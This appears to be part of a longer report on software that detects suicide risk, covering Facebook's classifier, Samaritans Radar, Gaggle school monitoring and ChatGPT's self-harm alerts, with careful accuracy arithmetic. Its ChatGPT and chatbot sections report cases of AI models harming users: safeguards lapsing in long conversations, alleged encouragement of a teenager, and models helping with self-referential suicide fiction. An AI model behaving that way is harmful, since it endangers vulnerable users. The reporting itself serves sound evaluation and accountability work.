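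A fall in waiting times after software launches doesn't prove that the software caused it. In *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019) studied a system that sorts posts by urgency on a forum that the charity ReachOut runs for young Australians. The median time for a moderator to answer a crisis post fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 29 minutes. But once the researchers accounted for how busy the forum was and how many moderators were online, they found a clear effect of the system only on less urgent posts, not on crisis posts. Crisis posts were rare, so the researchers may have missed a real effect. At Cerebral, the software is a more convincing cause of the drop from nine hours because it alerts a dedicated team within minutes, though the drop depended as much on the team watching the channel as on the model.

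### Whether patients do better

None of these systems has been shown to change what happens to patients. Swaminathan and colleagues leave the study of hospital stays and emergency visits to future work, and Milne and colleagues did not measure the well-being of forum members. Crisis Text Line's *Research & Impact* summarises a 2022 study by Gould and colleagues in which nearly 90% of suicidal texters called the conversation helpful and nearly half said they felt less suicidal. These results are encouraging evidence about talking to a counsellor, but they don't show whether reaching one five minutes sooner makes a difference.

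It is reasonable to expect some benefit from triage, since a suicidal crisis can pass or worsen within hours, and a reply the next morning may come too late. The benefit is probably larger where triage shortens a nine-hour wait than where it shortens an eight-minute one. A trial that randomly denied priority to people the software had flagged would be hard to defend. But a service could compare people who scored just above the threshold with those just below it, because the two groups would be at similar risk but would have waited for different lengths of time. Dent and colleagues made much the same kind of comparison with veterans.

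An anonymous text line could measure only what happens before the conversation ends, such as how many people give up waiting and how many need an emergency response. Cerebral holds its patients' medical records, so it could also look for later emergency department visits that appear in them.

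## Scanning people who did not ask for help: Facebook and school software

Someone who texts a crisis line has asked for a conversation, so a false alarm only changes their place in the queue. Other systems scan what people write to friends, to teachers or to nobody in particular, and alert someone the writer did not choose. Suicidal thoughts are much rarer in such writing than in messages to a crisis line, so if a program were equally accurate on both, a larger share of its alarms would be false. Each false alarm can also do more harm, because it may send a police officer to the writer's home.

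### Samaritans Radar

The British charity Samaritans launched an early system of this kind on 29 October 2014. Samaritans Radar searched tweets for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed any of the writer's followers who had signed up for alerts. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a friend's worrying tweet. The charity drew on a 2013 study that had found an association between rates of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. That association concerns whole populations and doesn't show that an alert about one person is likely to be right.

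People mocked Radar's false alarms, according to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. The more serious objections would have applied even if the program had been perfectly accurate. Radar did not tell people that someone was monitoring them or ask for their consent. A bully could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when a target was most vulnerable. Twitter users with mental health problems also worried that people would start censoring their own tweets and lose a place where they had found support. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologised, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

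### How Facebook finds a post

Facebook's system sends alerts to the company's own staff. For years Facebook relied on users to report worrying posts, but they reported many late or not at all. In 2017 it began using machine learning to look for such posts, and Facebook (2018) explained the method on its engineering blog.

The engineers began with keywords, which also caught people joking that they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. They then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported, using the decisions of Facebook's trained reviewers as labels. The team had few true cases and an almost unlimited supply of ordinary posts for comparison, and early models flagged too many jokes to be useful. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) attributes the improvement to using a smaller set of negative examples, the posts that users had reported but reviewers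 had judged harmless. The word "kill" can distinguish a suicidal post from a holiday photo, but a model needs more specific cues to distinguish it from a joke about homework. The Twitter studies of schizophrenia did the opposite, comparing people who discussed the illness with random users.

The first version worked much like Crisis Text Line's 2017 model. It gave positive weights to short runs of words that were more common in posts reviewers had judged suicidal, and negative weights to those that were less common. A second model did the same for the comments under the post. Facebook later added neural networks, which can treat words with similar meanings alike. One was trained only on comments under posts that reviewers had escalated for possible help in person. Friends of people in immediate danger tended to write "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew comments such as "Call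 anytime".

A final model combined these scores with other details, including the hour, the day of the week and the number of reactions. Posts that scored above a threshold went to a reviewer. If the reviewer thought the writer might be at risk, Facebook showed the writer helpline numbers and suggestions for contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, staff could call local emergency services.

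Comments give the software evidence that the post may lack, because friends often know what is happening in the writer's life. But a comment such as "Are you OK?" also means that somebody has already noticed. Facebook described friends' reports and comments as its strongest signal, so the software has less evidence about a person whose posts get no replies. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Rosen mentions videos the software found that might otherwise have gone unreported, but does not say how many.

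Human review can make a weak flag fairly reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 posts in a million express real suicidal thoughts, and that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 90 of those posts along with about 1,000 harmless ones, so its PPV is 8%. If reviewers keep 90% of the true cases and reject 95% of the false alarms, 81 true cases and 50 false alarms remain, and the PPV rises to 62%. But if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the software and reject only half of the false alarms, the PPV rises to only 14%.

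Facebook's classifier, like the crisis-line models, probably repeats some of the mistakes made by the people whose decisions it learned from. According to Facebook, those reviewers judge a post without talking to its writer.

### What the published counts measure

Facebook, now called Meta, has released several figures for what happened after a flag. Rosen and Card give the first two. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, gave the third in an interview for MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. The fourth comes from Meta (2026).

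| Date of the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 in a month | Welfare checks that followed detection by software |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 since 2017 | The same |
| November 2018 | 3,500 in a year | "Reports" that followed detection by software |
| July 2026 | Over 19,000 in 2025 | Referrals to emergency services worldwide, with no separate figure for software |

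The first two figures are consistent, since ten months at slightly over 100 a month comes to more than 1,000. The third is harder to reconcile with them. Going from about 1,000 checks in early September to 3,500 in November would have required around 1,250 a month, about twelve times the initial rate. Davis did say the technology was improving rapidly, but it seems more likely that "over 1,000" was a loose minimum, or that a "report" is a call to the emergency services, which may not lead to a visit. MPR News interprets the 3,500 as calls, at about ten a day.

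The 2025 figure works out at about 52 referrals a day, but it isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it doesn't separate posts found by software from posts that users reported. Software may account for much of the 2025 total. Mosseri (2020) reports in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that software detected more than 80% of the accounts that the company escalated to local organisations and emergency services in the United States between August and October 2020.

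Mosseri also reports that in spring 2020, software found over 90% of the suicide and self-harm content the company acted on before any user reported it. This percentage leaves out posts that neither the software nor a user noticed, so it doesn't measure the system's sensitivity. If the software found 900 of the 1,000 posts the company acted on, and the company overlooked another 1,000, the software's sensitivity would be 45%. The figure also includes content that the company removed for breaking its rules, whether or not the person who posted it was at risk.

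These numbers count what the company did. They do not include what responders found, so they do not show how many people were in danger.

### Outside the European Union

Facebook left the EU out when it extended the system beyond the United States in 2017. From November 2020, its software could hide EU posts that it rated likely to break the company's rules on suicide and self-harm, and delete those it rated very likely to. While the company discussed privacy with regulators, the software could not send these posts to human reviewers, so a post could be hidden or deleted without reaching anyone who might offer help.

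In April 2022, after talks with Britain's health department and data-protection regulator, Meta began sending posts from the UK to reviewers. The EU was then the only place where it did not send posts to reviewers. Meta's current page, *Suicide prevention*, says only that the technology helps people "in many countries".

Because the start dates differ, Meta could examine, for instance, whether British users who posted about suicide got help sooner after April 2022 than before, relative to users in the EU. An effect on deaths would be much harder to detect, since even the veterans' programme, with hundreds of thousands of observations, was too small for that. The scoping review *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* concludes that large, well-designed studies are still needed to find out whether such algorithms reduce suicides.

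### Accuracy, consent and the company's defence

Facebook refused to tell MPR News how accurate the system was, and neither its engineering post nor Meta's current page includes an accuracy figure. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* adds that Facebook has said little about what a "wellness check" involves or what the company does with the data afterwards.

Davis's explanation was that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the model's workings private, but Facebook had already published many of them, including the comments that raise a score. Knowing the PPV would not help anyone evade or trigger an alert.

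Without such figures, outsiders have only individual cases as evidence. Advisory Board (2019) summarises a *New York Times* report about a woman whose post Facebook had flagged. Police made her go to a hospital for screening, although she told them she was not having suicidal thoughts. People sometimes deny such thoughts, so her answer does not prove that the flag was wrong, but it was the closest thing to a reference standard available at the time.

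The biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous published the best-known criticism, *Ethics, transparency, and public health*, in February 2019. It describes a dilemma between evidence-based care and innovation that comes before the evidence. CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* reports that they called Facebook's effort innovative but wanted it to meet the standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent. Torous doubted that the average user knew about the screening.

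According to CBS News, Facebook responded that it was not collecting health data, because the technology does not measure a person's overall suicide risk or anything about their mental health. This fairly describes the classifier, which scores posts, but is less convincing for the whole process, in which a reviewer decides whether the writer is at risk and may send the police.

Facebook employees had published a longer defence the year before, *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018). It explains how they balanced competing values and interests while building the tools. The article shows that the company had considered the ethics, but Barnett and Torous's complaint was that no outsider had a part in the decision.

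Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019) that calls to the police expose users to warrantless searches, violent confrontations and worse mental health. He concludes that the risks are high, the benefits are unclear and Facebook should do less of this monitoring. He also told MPR News that people who feared a police visit might stop talking openly about suicide, which was also an objection to Radar.

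In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, Toomey calls the argument for regulating Facebook's algorithm like medicine "misguided and alarmist", though he too would like more data. He and Marks disagree partly about whether Facebook should have to show a benefit before using the system. Marks thinks it should, while Toomey would let a promising system run in the meantime. Both positions were easier to defend in 2019, when the system was about two years old, than they are after nine years without published results. Facebook has made tens of thousands of referrals, and it could at least ask the emergency services about the outcomes of a sample of those referrals.

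### What Meta does now

Meta still uses software to find posts on Facebook and Instagram and to decide which ones its reviewers see first. It has also begun to scan conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Since July 2026, parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the UK, Australia and Canada have received an alert if their teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Meta planned to offer the alerts worldwide by the end of the year. Parents using the tools were already getting alerts about repeated Instagram searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm.

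A dedicated AI system looks for chats in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves, and a person reviews each flagged chat before Meta alerts the parent. Meta chose a low threshold and sends alerts even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. It is unusually open about this and acknowledges that some alerts will be unnecessary, but it has not published a false-alarm rate.

Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about Meta AI users, including adults, who seem to be at imminent risk. The older system relied heavily on comments from worried friends, which these chats lack, but the chatbot can ask users what they meant.

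### School accounts in Lawrence, Kansas

The law professor Ryan Calo warned in the MPR News report that monitoring often starts with something everyone agrees is terrible, such as suicide, and then spreads to other purposes. Thousands of American school districts use Gaggle or a competitor such as Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. A single program may look for self-harm, violence, bullying and nudity.

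The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, introduced the monitoring software Gaggle in November 2023. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025), Gaggle searched pupils' emails and online accounts for keywords such as "suicide", "bomb" and "gun". It also used AI and human moderators to scan pictures, videos, attachments and links.

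The companies rarely disclose how often their alerts are wrong. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports on Lawrence's data, which the Associated Press obtained through a public records request. In ten months Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. That leaves somewhat over 400, which implies a PPV of about 35%. More than 200 of the false alarms, about a sixth of all alerts, came from homework.

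One former pupil, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials called in an entire photography class about suspected nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from the class's school accounts, so pupils had to use their own copies to show that the pictures were harmless. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

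By comparison, crisis specialists at the telehealth company Cerebral confirmed about 66% of their system's flags. But Cerebral's patients were writing to a mental-health team, and its software looked only for crises. Lawrence's 35% covers every kind of alert, so the figure for suicide risk alone could be higher or lower.

"Nonissue" is also an imperfect label, because it records a school official's decision, which can be wrong in either direction. A pupil may deny having meant a worrying sentence when an administrator asks about it, and a short story for an English class may describe the writer's own thoughts. An alert that officials did pursue may have concerned a picture rather than text, or a pupil who was never in danger. So the 35% is best read as the share of alerts that officials thought deserved attention.

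Nobody can calculate Gaggle's sensitivity from these data, because nobody read the files it did not flag. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that student journalists in Lawrence sent test messages about self-harm and Gaggle failed to detect them. The test shows that Gaggle misses some cases, but not how many. Later events would not reveal every missed case either, because many young people with suicidal thoughts tell no adult and never come to a hospital's attention.

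The specificity is also unknown, but it is probably very high. If pupils produced a million emails and documents in those ten months, roughly 800 false alarms would mean that Gaggle wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 harmless items. Officials would still have found nothing of concern in two out of three alerts.

Alert counts from different districts are not comparable. Polk County in Florida has more than 100,000 pupils, far more than Lawrence, but its school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. That is about ten a month, compared with 120 in Lawrence. The Polk figure may include only alerts serious enough to reach the safety officers, or the district may have used different settings.

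### When an alert leads to the police

The Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. The hospitalisations took place under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. They do not confirm that the alerts were right, because an officer can order an evaluation on suspicion and the clinicians may find no danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

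In Tennessee in August 2023, Gaggle flagged a message by a 13-year-old girl in a chat linked to her school email. Friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, and when one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, police interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell, unable to speak to her parents. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks and required her to have a psychological evaluation and to spend 20 days at an alternative school.

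The girl's mother blamed technology that picks up words and ignores context. The software contributed, but the message was a threat when read alone, and a careful reader who saw only that line might also have passed it on. The adults who received the alert could have read the rest of the chat, but a state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

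Lurye also describes two pupils at a school in West Palm Beach who typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert flagged it, and staff took the pupils away about five minutes later, according to a pupil who interviewed the teacher for the school newspaper. Software that reads deleted drafts captures thoughts the writer decided not to express, and an angry sentence someone erased is presumably weaker evidence of intent than one they sent.

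### Pupils nobody had noticed

The main argument for the software is that it can draw attention to struggling pupils who have not told an adult. Patterson says Gaggle is meant to find early warning signs so that schools can step in before a problem becomes a police matter. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems says its product helps understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive". Educators told the Associated Press that such programs had saved lives, and officials in Lawrence say theirs has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

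The argument is plausible because many people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves. If "dozens" means 50, and all 50 fell within the ten months that the Associated Press analysed, about one alert in 24 concerned an imminent threat. Many parents would accept 23 unneeded conversations with a counsellor to find that one pupil, but they might not accept 23 unneeded visits from the police.

Those who make this argument have not shown how often it holds. The published Lawrence figures do not separate pupils staff were already worried about from those nobody had noticed, and only the second group supports the argument. For each alert, a school could easily record which group the pupil was in. In a study Smith describes, Alison O'Daffer, Wendy Liu and Cinnamon Bloss examined 17 companies, found a "notable lack of transparency" about how the products work, and questioned their effectiveness in preventing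 violence.

Pupils suing the Lawrence school district allege that Gaggle frequently intercepted their messages about mental health before they reached the intended teachers, counsellors or parents, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (2025). If so, the software also hindered some pupils who had already decided to ask for help.

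### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students, several of them student journalists, sued the district in August 2025. They argue that scanning everyone's files without suspicion is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, and that monitoring and removing their work violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. The district agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from the scanning, but the plaintiffs say it never carried out that agreement.

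That autumn the district asked the court to dismiss the case because it no longer used Gaggle. It did not mention that it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product that it expected to cost about $35,000 a year less. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that switching suppliers did not end the case, as The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports. She dismissed the claims of pupils who had graduated and those against the school board and two administrators, but let the constitutional claims against the district continue. The district says it still monitors pupils to comply with child-safety laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act.

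Vratil also found that the district had broken the state's open-records law by failing to answer student journalists' requests for documents about the switch. In June she ruled that it had not acted in good faith and compared its conduct to "stonewalling" in an earlier case, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the district must pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees.

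The public learned about Gaggle's false alarms in Lawrence from documents released under open-records law. Anyone can request such documents from a school district, but Meta, a private company, has no equivalent duty to release its reviewers' decisions. The jury trial in Lawrence is due to start on 4 January 2027.

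## ChatGPT's detection of self-harm and its alerts to other people

Some people tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts they have shared with nobody else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses software to look for signs of self-harm in users' conversations, and since September 2025 it has sometimes alerted another person. Like a crisis line, ChatGPT can reply at once and ask what the user meant. But most people use it for other things, so true cases are rare, as they are in school files and Facebook posts.

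### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's October estimates of how often signs of a crisis appear.

| Share | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users | Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent |
| 0.05% of messages | Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent |
| 0.07% of weekly users | Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania |

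The first two rows measure different things, because the figure for messages also includes thoughts of suicide without any intention to act, and messages that only hint at suicide. OpenAI says these initial estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

Journalists soon turned the first percentage into a number of people. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* cited ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives 1.2 million people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used 900 million and got 1.35 million. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* mentions 1.2 billion users in October 2026, which would give 1.8 million, but only if the percentage has stayed the same for a year.

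OpenAI's software detects text that fits a description, so none of these figures is a count of people in danger. The company explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the true cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The true share of users could be lower or higher than the share the software flags. The number of cases it finds equals its flags multiplied by its precision, and also equals all the true cases multiplied by its recall, so

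true share = flagged share × precision / recall

If 0.15% is simply the share of users the software flagged, the true share depends on the software's precision and recall. It would be 0.075% if precision were 40% and recall 80%, and 0.30% if precision were 80% and recall 40%. OpenAI gives neither precision nor recall and does not say whether it corrected its estimate for errors. Its main posts about mental-health safeguards between February and July 2026 do not include either measure or a newer estimate of prevalence.

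Counting users rather than messages can also raise the false alarm rate, because one mistaken flag is enough to count someone for the whole week. If software judged messages one at a time and wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100,000, and each user sent 100 messages a week, it would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users, two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI's actual method may be much more accurate than this, and it would need to be for false alarms to make up only a small share of that figure.

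OpenAI could estimate the detector's precision by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations. Recall is harder to measure because a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain only about one with any sign of suicidal thoughts. Both estimates would rely on clinicians' judgment of the text, without asking the people who wrote it.

### How ChatGPT replies

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to any risk it recognises by refusing to give instructions for self-harm, acknowledging the person's feelings and suggesting a crisis service, such as the 988 lifeline in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Separate classifiers check its replies and block those that break OpenAI's rules.

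More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies on mental-health topics in 2025. In 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. But across the mental-health topics, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, similar to the agreement among clinicians who judged recognition in DistressBench. This agreement rate is about what ChatGPT should write, so it does not measure how well clinicians or ChatGPT can tell who is suicidal.

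An automated test rated the new GPT-5's replies 91% compliant with OpenAI's rules, up from 77% for the version released that August. The test covered several kinds of desired behaviour, so ABC7 News was wrong to interpret the remaining 9% as the share of cases in which ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as a crisis helpline. The error rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong.

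ChatGPT's safeguards have been especially weak in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. The company also found that its classifiers sometimes failed to block a reply because they rated it as less severe than it was.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a model writes short "safety summaries" of worrying things a user has mentioned. ChatGPT can consult these in later chats for a limited time, which may help it recognize risk in a question that looks harmless alone. In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses increased by 50% within long conversations and, with GPT-5.5 Instant, by 39% across separate ones. The company does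 not give the starting rates, so the 50% increase could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to the user in later conversations, for instance if the model recorded a line from a short story as the user's own plan.

### Alerts to parents

Parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's since September 2025. If software detects signs of acute distress and a trained reviewer agrees, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or phone notification. The parents cannot read the conversation. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI extended the alerts to teenagers whose accounts it closes over violence, and in August 2026 it added alerts for eating disorders.

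Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts (Youth AI Safety Institute, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Posing as four fictional teenagers, they wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

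Testers did receive four alerts on two accounts that they used for weeks. The first account received two alerts after 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and the other came three days after it. Testers used the second account after OpenAI launched its ChatGPT for Teens settings in August 2026. That account received two alerts after 251 such prompts, each within an hour of testing on the subject.

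The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. That may be right, but the new and older accounts also differed in other ways. The new accounts were free, while at least the later of the two older accounts was paid. OpenAI also told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long. Others had been and still produced no alert, so the delay cannot explain every failure. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect how its safeguards work in practice.

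The tests also can't show why a parent received no alert. The software may have missed the disclosures, or it may have flagged them and a reviewer may have decided against telling the parent. In one case a reviewer would have had a good reason to withhold an alert, because the invented girl lived with an abusive father and wrote that contacting him would put her in danger.

In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute asked how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often they fail to arrive, but only OpenAI has the data to answer.

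### Referrals that went missing

To check what ChatGPT told teenagers, the same testers sent it 201 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Psychiatrists had judged that all of these prompts needed a crisis resource.

| What the reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
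| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, about one reply in four contained no crisis or medical resource. But 94% of all replies encouraged the teenager to talk to an adult, so ChatGPT had probably detected a problem in most of the cases where it gave no resource. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share with any resource stayed at 88%.

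ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of the prompts called for them. Such unneeded messages may help explain why OpenAI's figures seem to contradict the tests. The company told Fried that its larger-scale data show more hotline messages reaching users under 18. If more of those messages go to teenagers who do not need them, the total can rise even while the share of serious cases that get one falls.

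The institute did not measure how often its experts agreed with one another. The two rounds of testing were also weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could have caused some of the differences.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes a feature that lets adults name another adult for OpenAI to alert about possible self-harm. The contact must accept the role within a week. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the exchange, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message explaining that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no quotations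 from the chat.

This design avoids the main faults of Samaritans Radar, which let anyone follow a person's distress without that person knowing. A ChatGPT user chooses the contact, can remove them at any time and learns that an alert may be coming. The warning could prompt some people to call their contact themselves, but it could also lead others to take back what they wrote or stop confiding in ChatGPT.

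Because the feature requires consent, it protects only people who set it up in advance. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that a person in crisis may struggle with the setup. Someone determined to hide their thoughts from family and friends has little reason to look for the feature.

Human review also limits how many alerts OpenAI can send. If 1.35 million users a week show explicit signs of planning or intent, that is about 8,000 an hour, far more than a small team could read. Reviewers must therefore see only a fraction of them, such as serious cases among people who have a contact or a linked parent. Even that fraction could be difficult to review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to check.

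OpenAI acknowledges that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". A person reviews every case before an alert goes out, so the company could publish the share of software flags that reviewers confirm, as the telehealth company Cerebral did for its crisis messages. It could also ask the people it alerted what they found.

### A crisis banner that came and went

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. It is supposed to show people at high risk a message about the 988 lifeline. Researchers led by a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it in a study published in *Nature Medicine* that February. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026), the researchers wrote medical cases from 21 specialties and tried each in 16 variations,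 changing details such as the patient's race or how much the patient played down the symptoms.

Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, reports that a "consumer health chatbot", apparently ChatGPT Health, showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 55%. The banner sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but not in others where the person described a specific plan for self-harm. This pattern is more worrying than the rate. A system that is merely too cautious about raising alarms should still respond most often to the clearest danger, and lowering its threshold would help. If it responds more readily to vague thoughts than to a plan, a lower threshold would add false alarms without correcting that tendency.

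When no banner appears, the written reply may still have addressed the danger, because the banner and the reply can come from different parts of a system. The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of emergencies. That figure covers medical emergencies of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health misses suicide risk.

### Two people who told ChatGPT

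Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reports that she had hidden the depth of her distress from her parents and her best friend, and that her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had been using as a therapist called Harry.

ChatGPT recognised at least some of the danger, because it recommended the 988 lifeline. Nobody knows whether Rottenberg contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and arrange care. In February 2025, ChatGPT could suggest this but had no way to alert anyone. Rottenberg's mother believes that the chatbot also kept her daughter from opening up to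 other people. The conversations alone cannot show whether it did, since she might have told nobody even without it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged him. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of intentionally weakening its self-harm safeguards before his death. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened.

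If the allegation is true, the software detected the risk many times and the failure came afterwards. A *New York Times* account, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, makes this plausible. It reports that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress, so software could have scored every message without any person seeing the scores.

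OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and argued in its court response that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That would suggest that ChatGPT detected the risk, but it leaves open whether repeating the same advice was an adequate response. OpenAI points out in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that first filings in such lawsuits often leave out relevant facts, a caution that also applies to its own filings.

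Better detection would have changed little in either case if ChatGPT had still responded only with a hotline number. Parental alerts and Trusted Contact go further by notifying another person. Adam's parents could have received an alert if the system had existed and their accounts had been linked to his. For Trusted Contact to alert anyone about Rottenberg, she would have had to nominate one of the people she was hiding her thoughts from.

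### Calling the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Facebook does ask emergency services to check on people. OpenAI's choice spares users an unwanted police visit, but if someone in immediate danger has no linked parent or contact, their safety depends on whether they follow ChatGPT's advice.

OpenAI handles threats to other people differently from self-harm. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI stopped requiring that the user mention a target, a means and a time. It had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and later told the Canadian government that it would have referred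 the account to them under the new criteria.

### Claude, Gemini and other chatbots

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also runs a classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with crisis services. Google's Gemini shows users how to reach a crisis line. Only the user sees these messages, but Meta, like OpenAI, can alert a teenager's parents.

Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave, compared models from eight developers, including OpenAI, in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to compare their public apps with the versions that software developers use. Apart from showing banners, the apps were not generally safer than those versions.

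The newest models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, and they connected people with human support more often than older models did. They did worse when the signs of danger appeared in a request for help with a task. Several were still willing to help with creative writing when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide. Refusing all fiction about suicide would not be a good solution, because most people who write it are presumably not writing about their own suicide.

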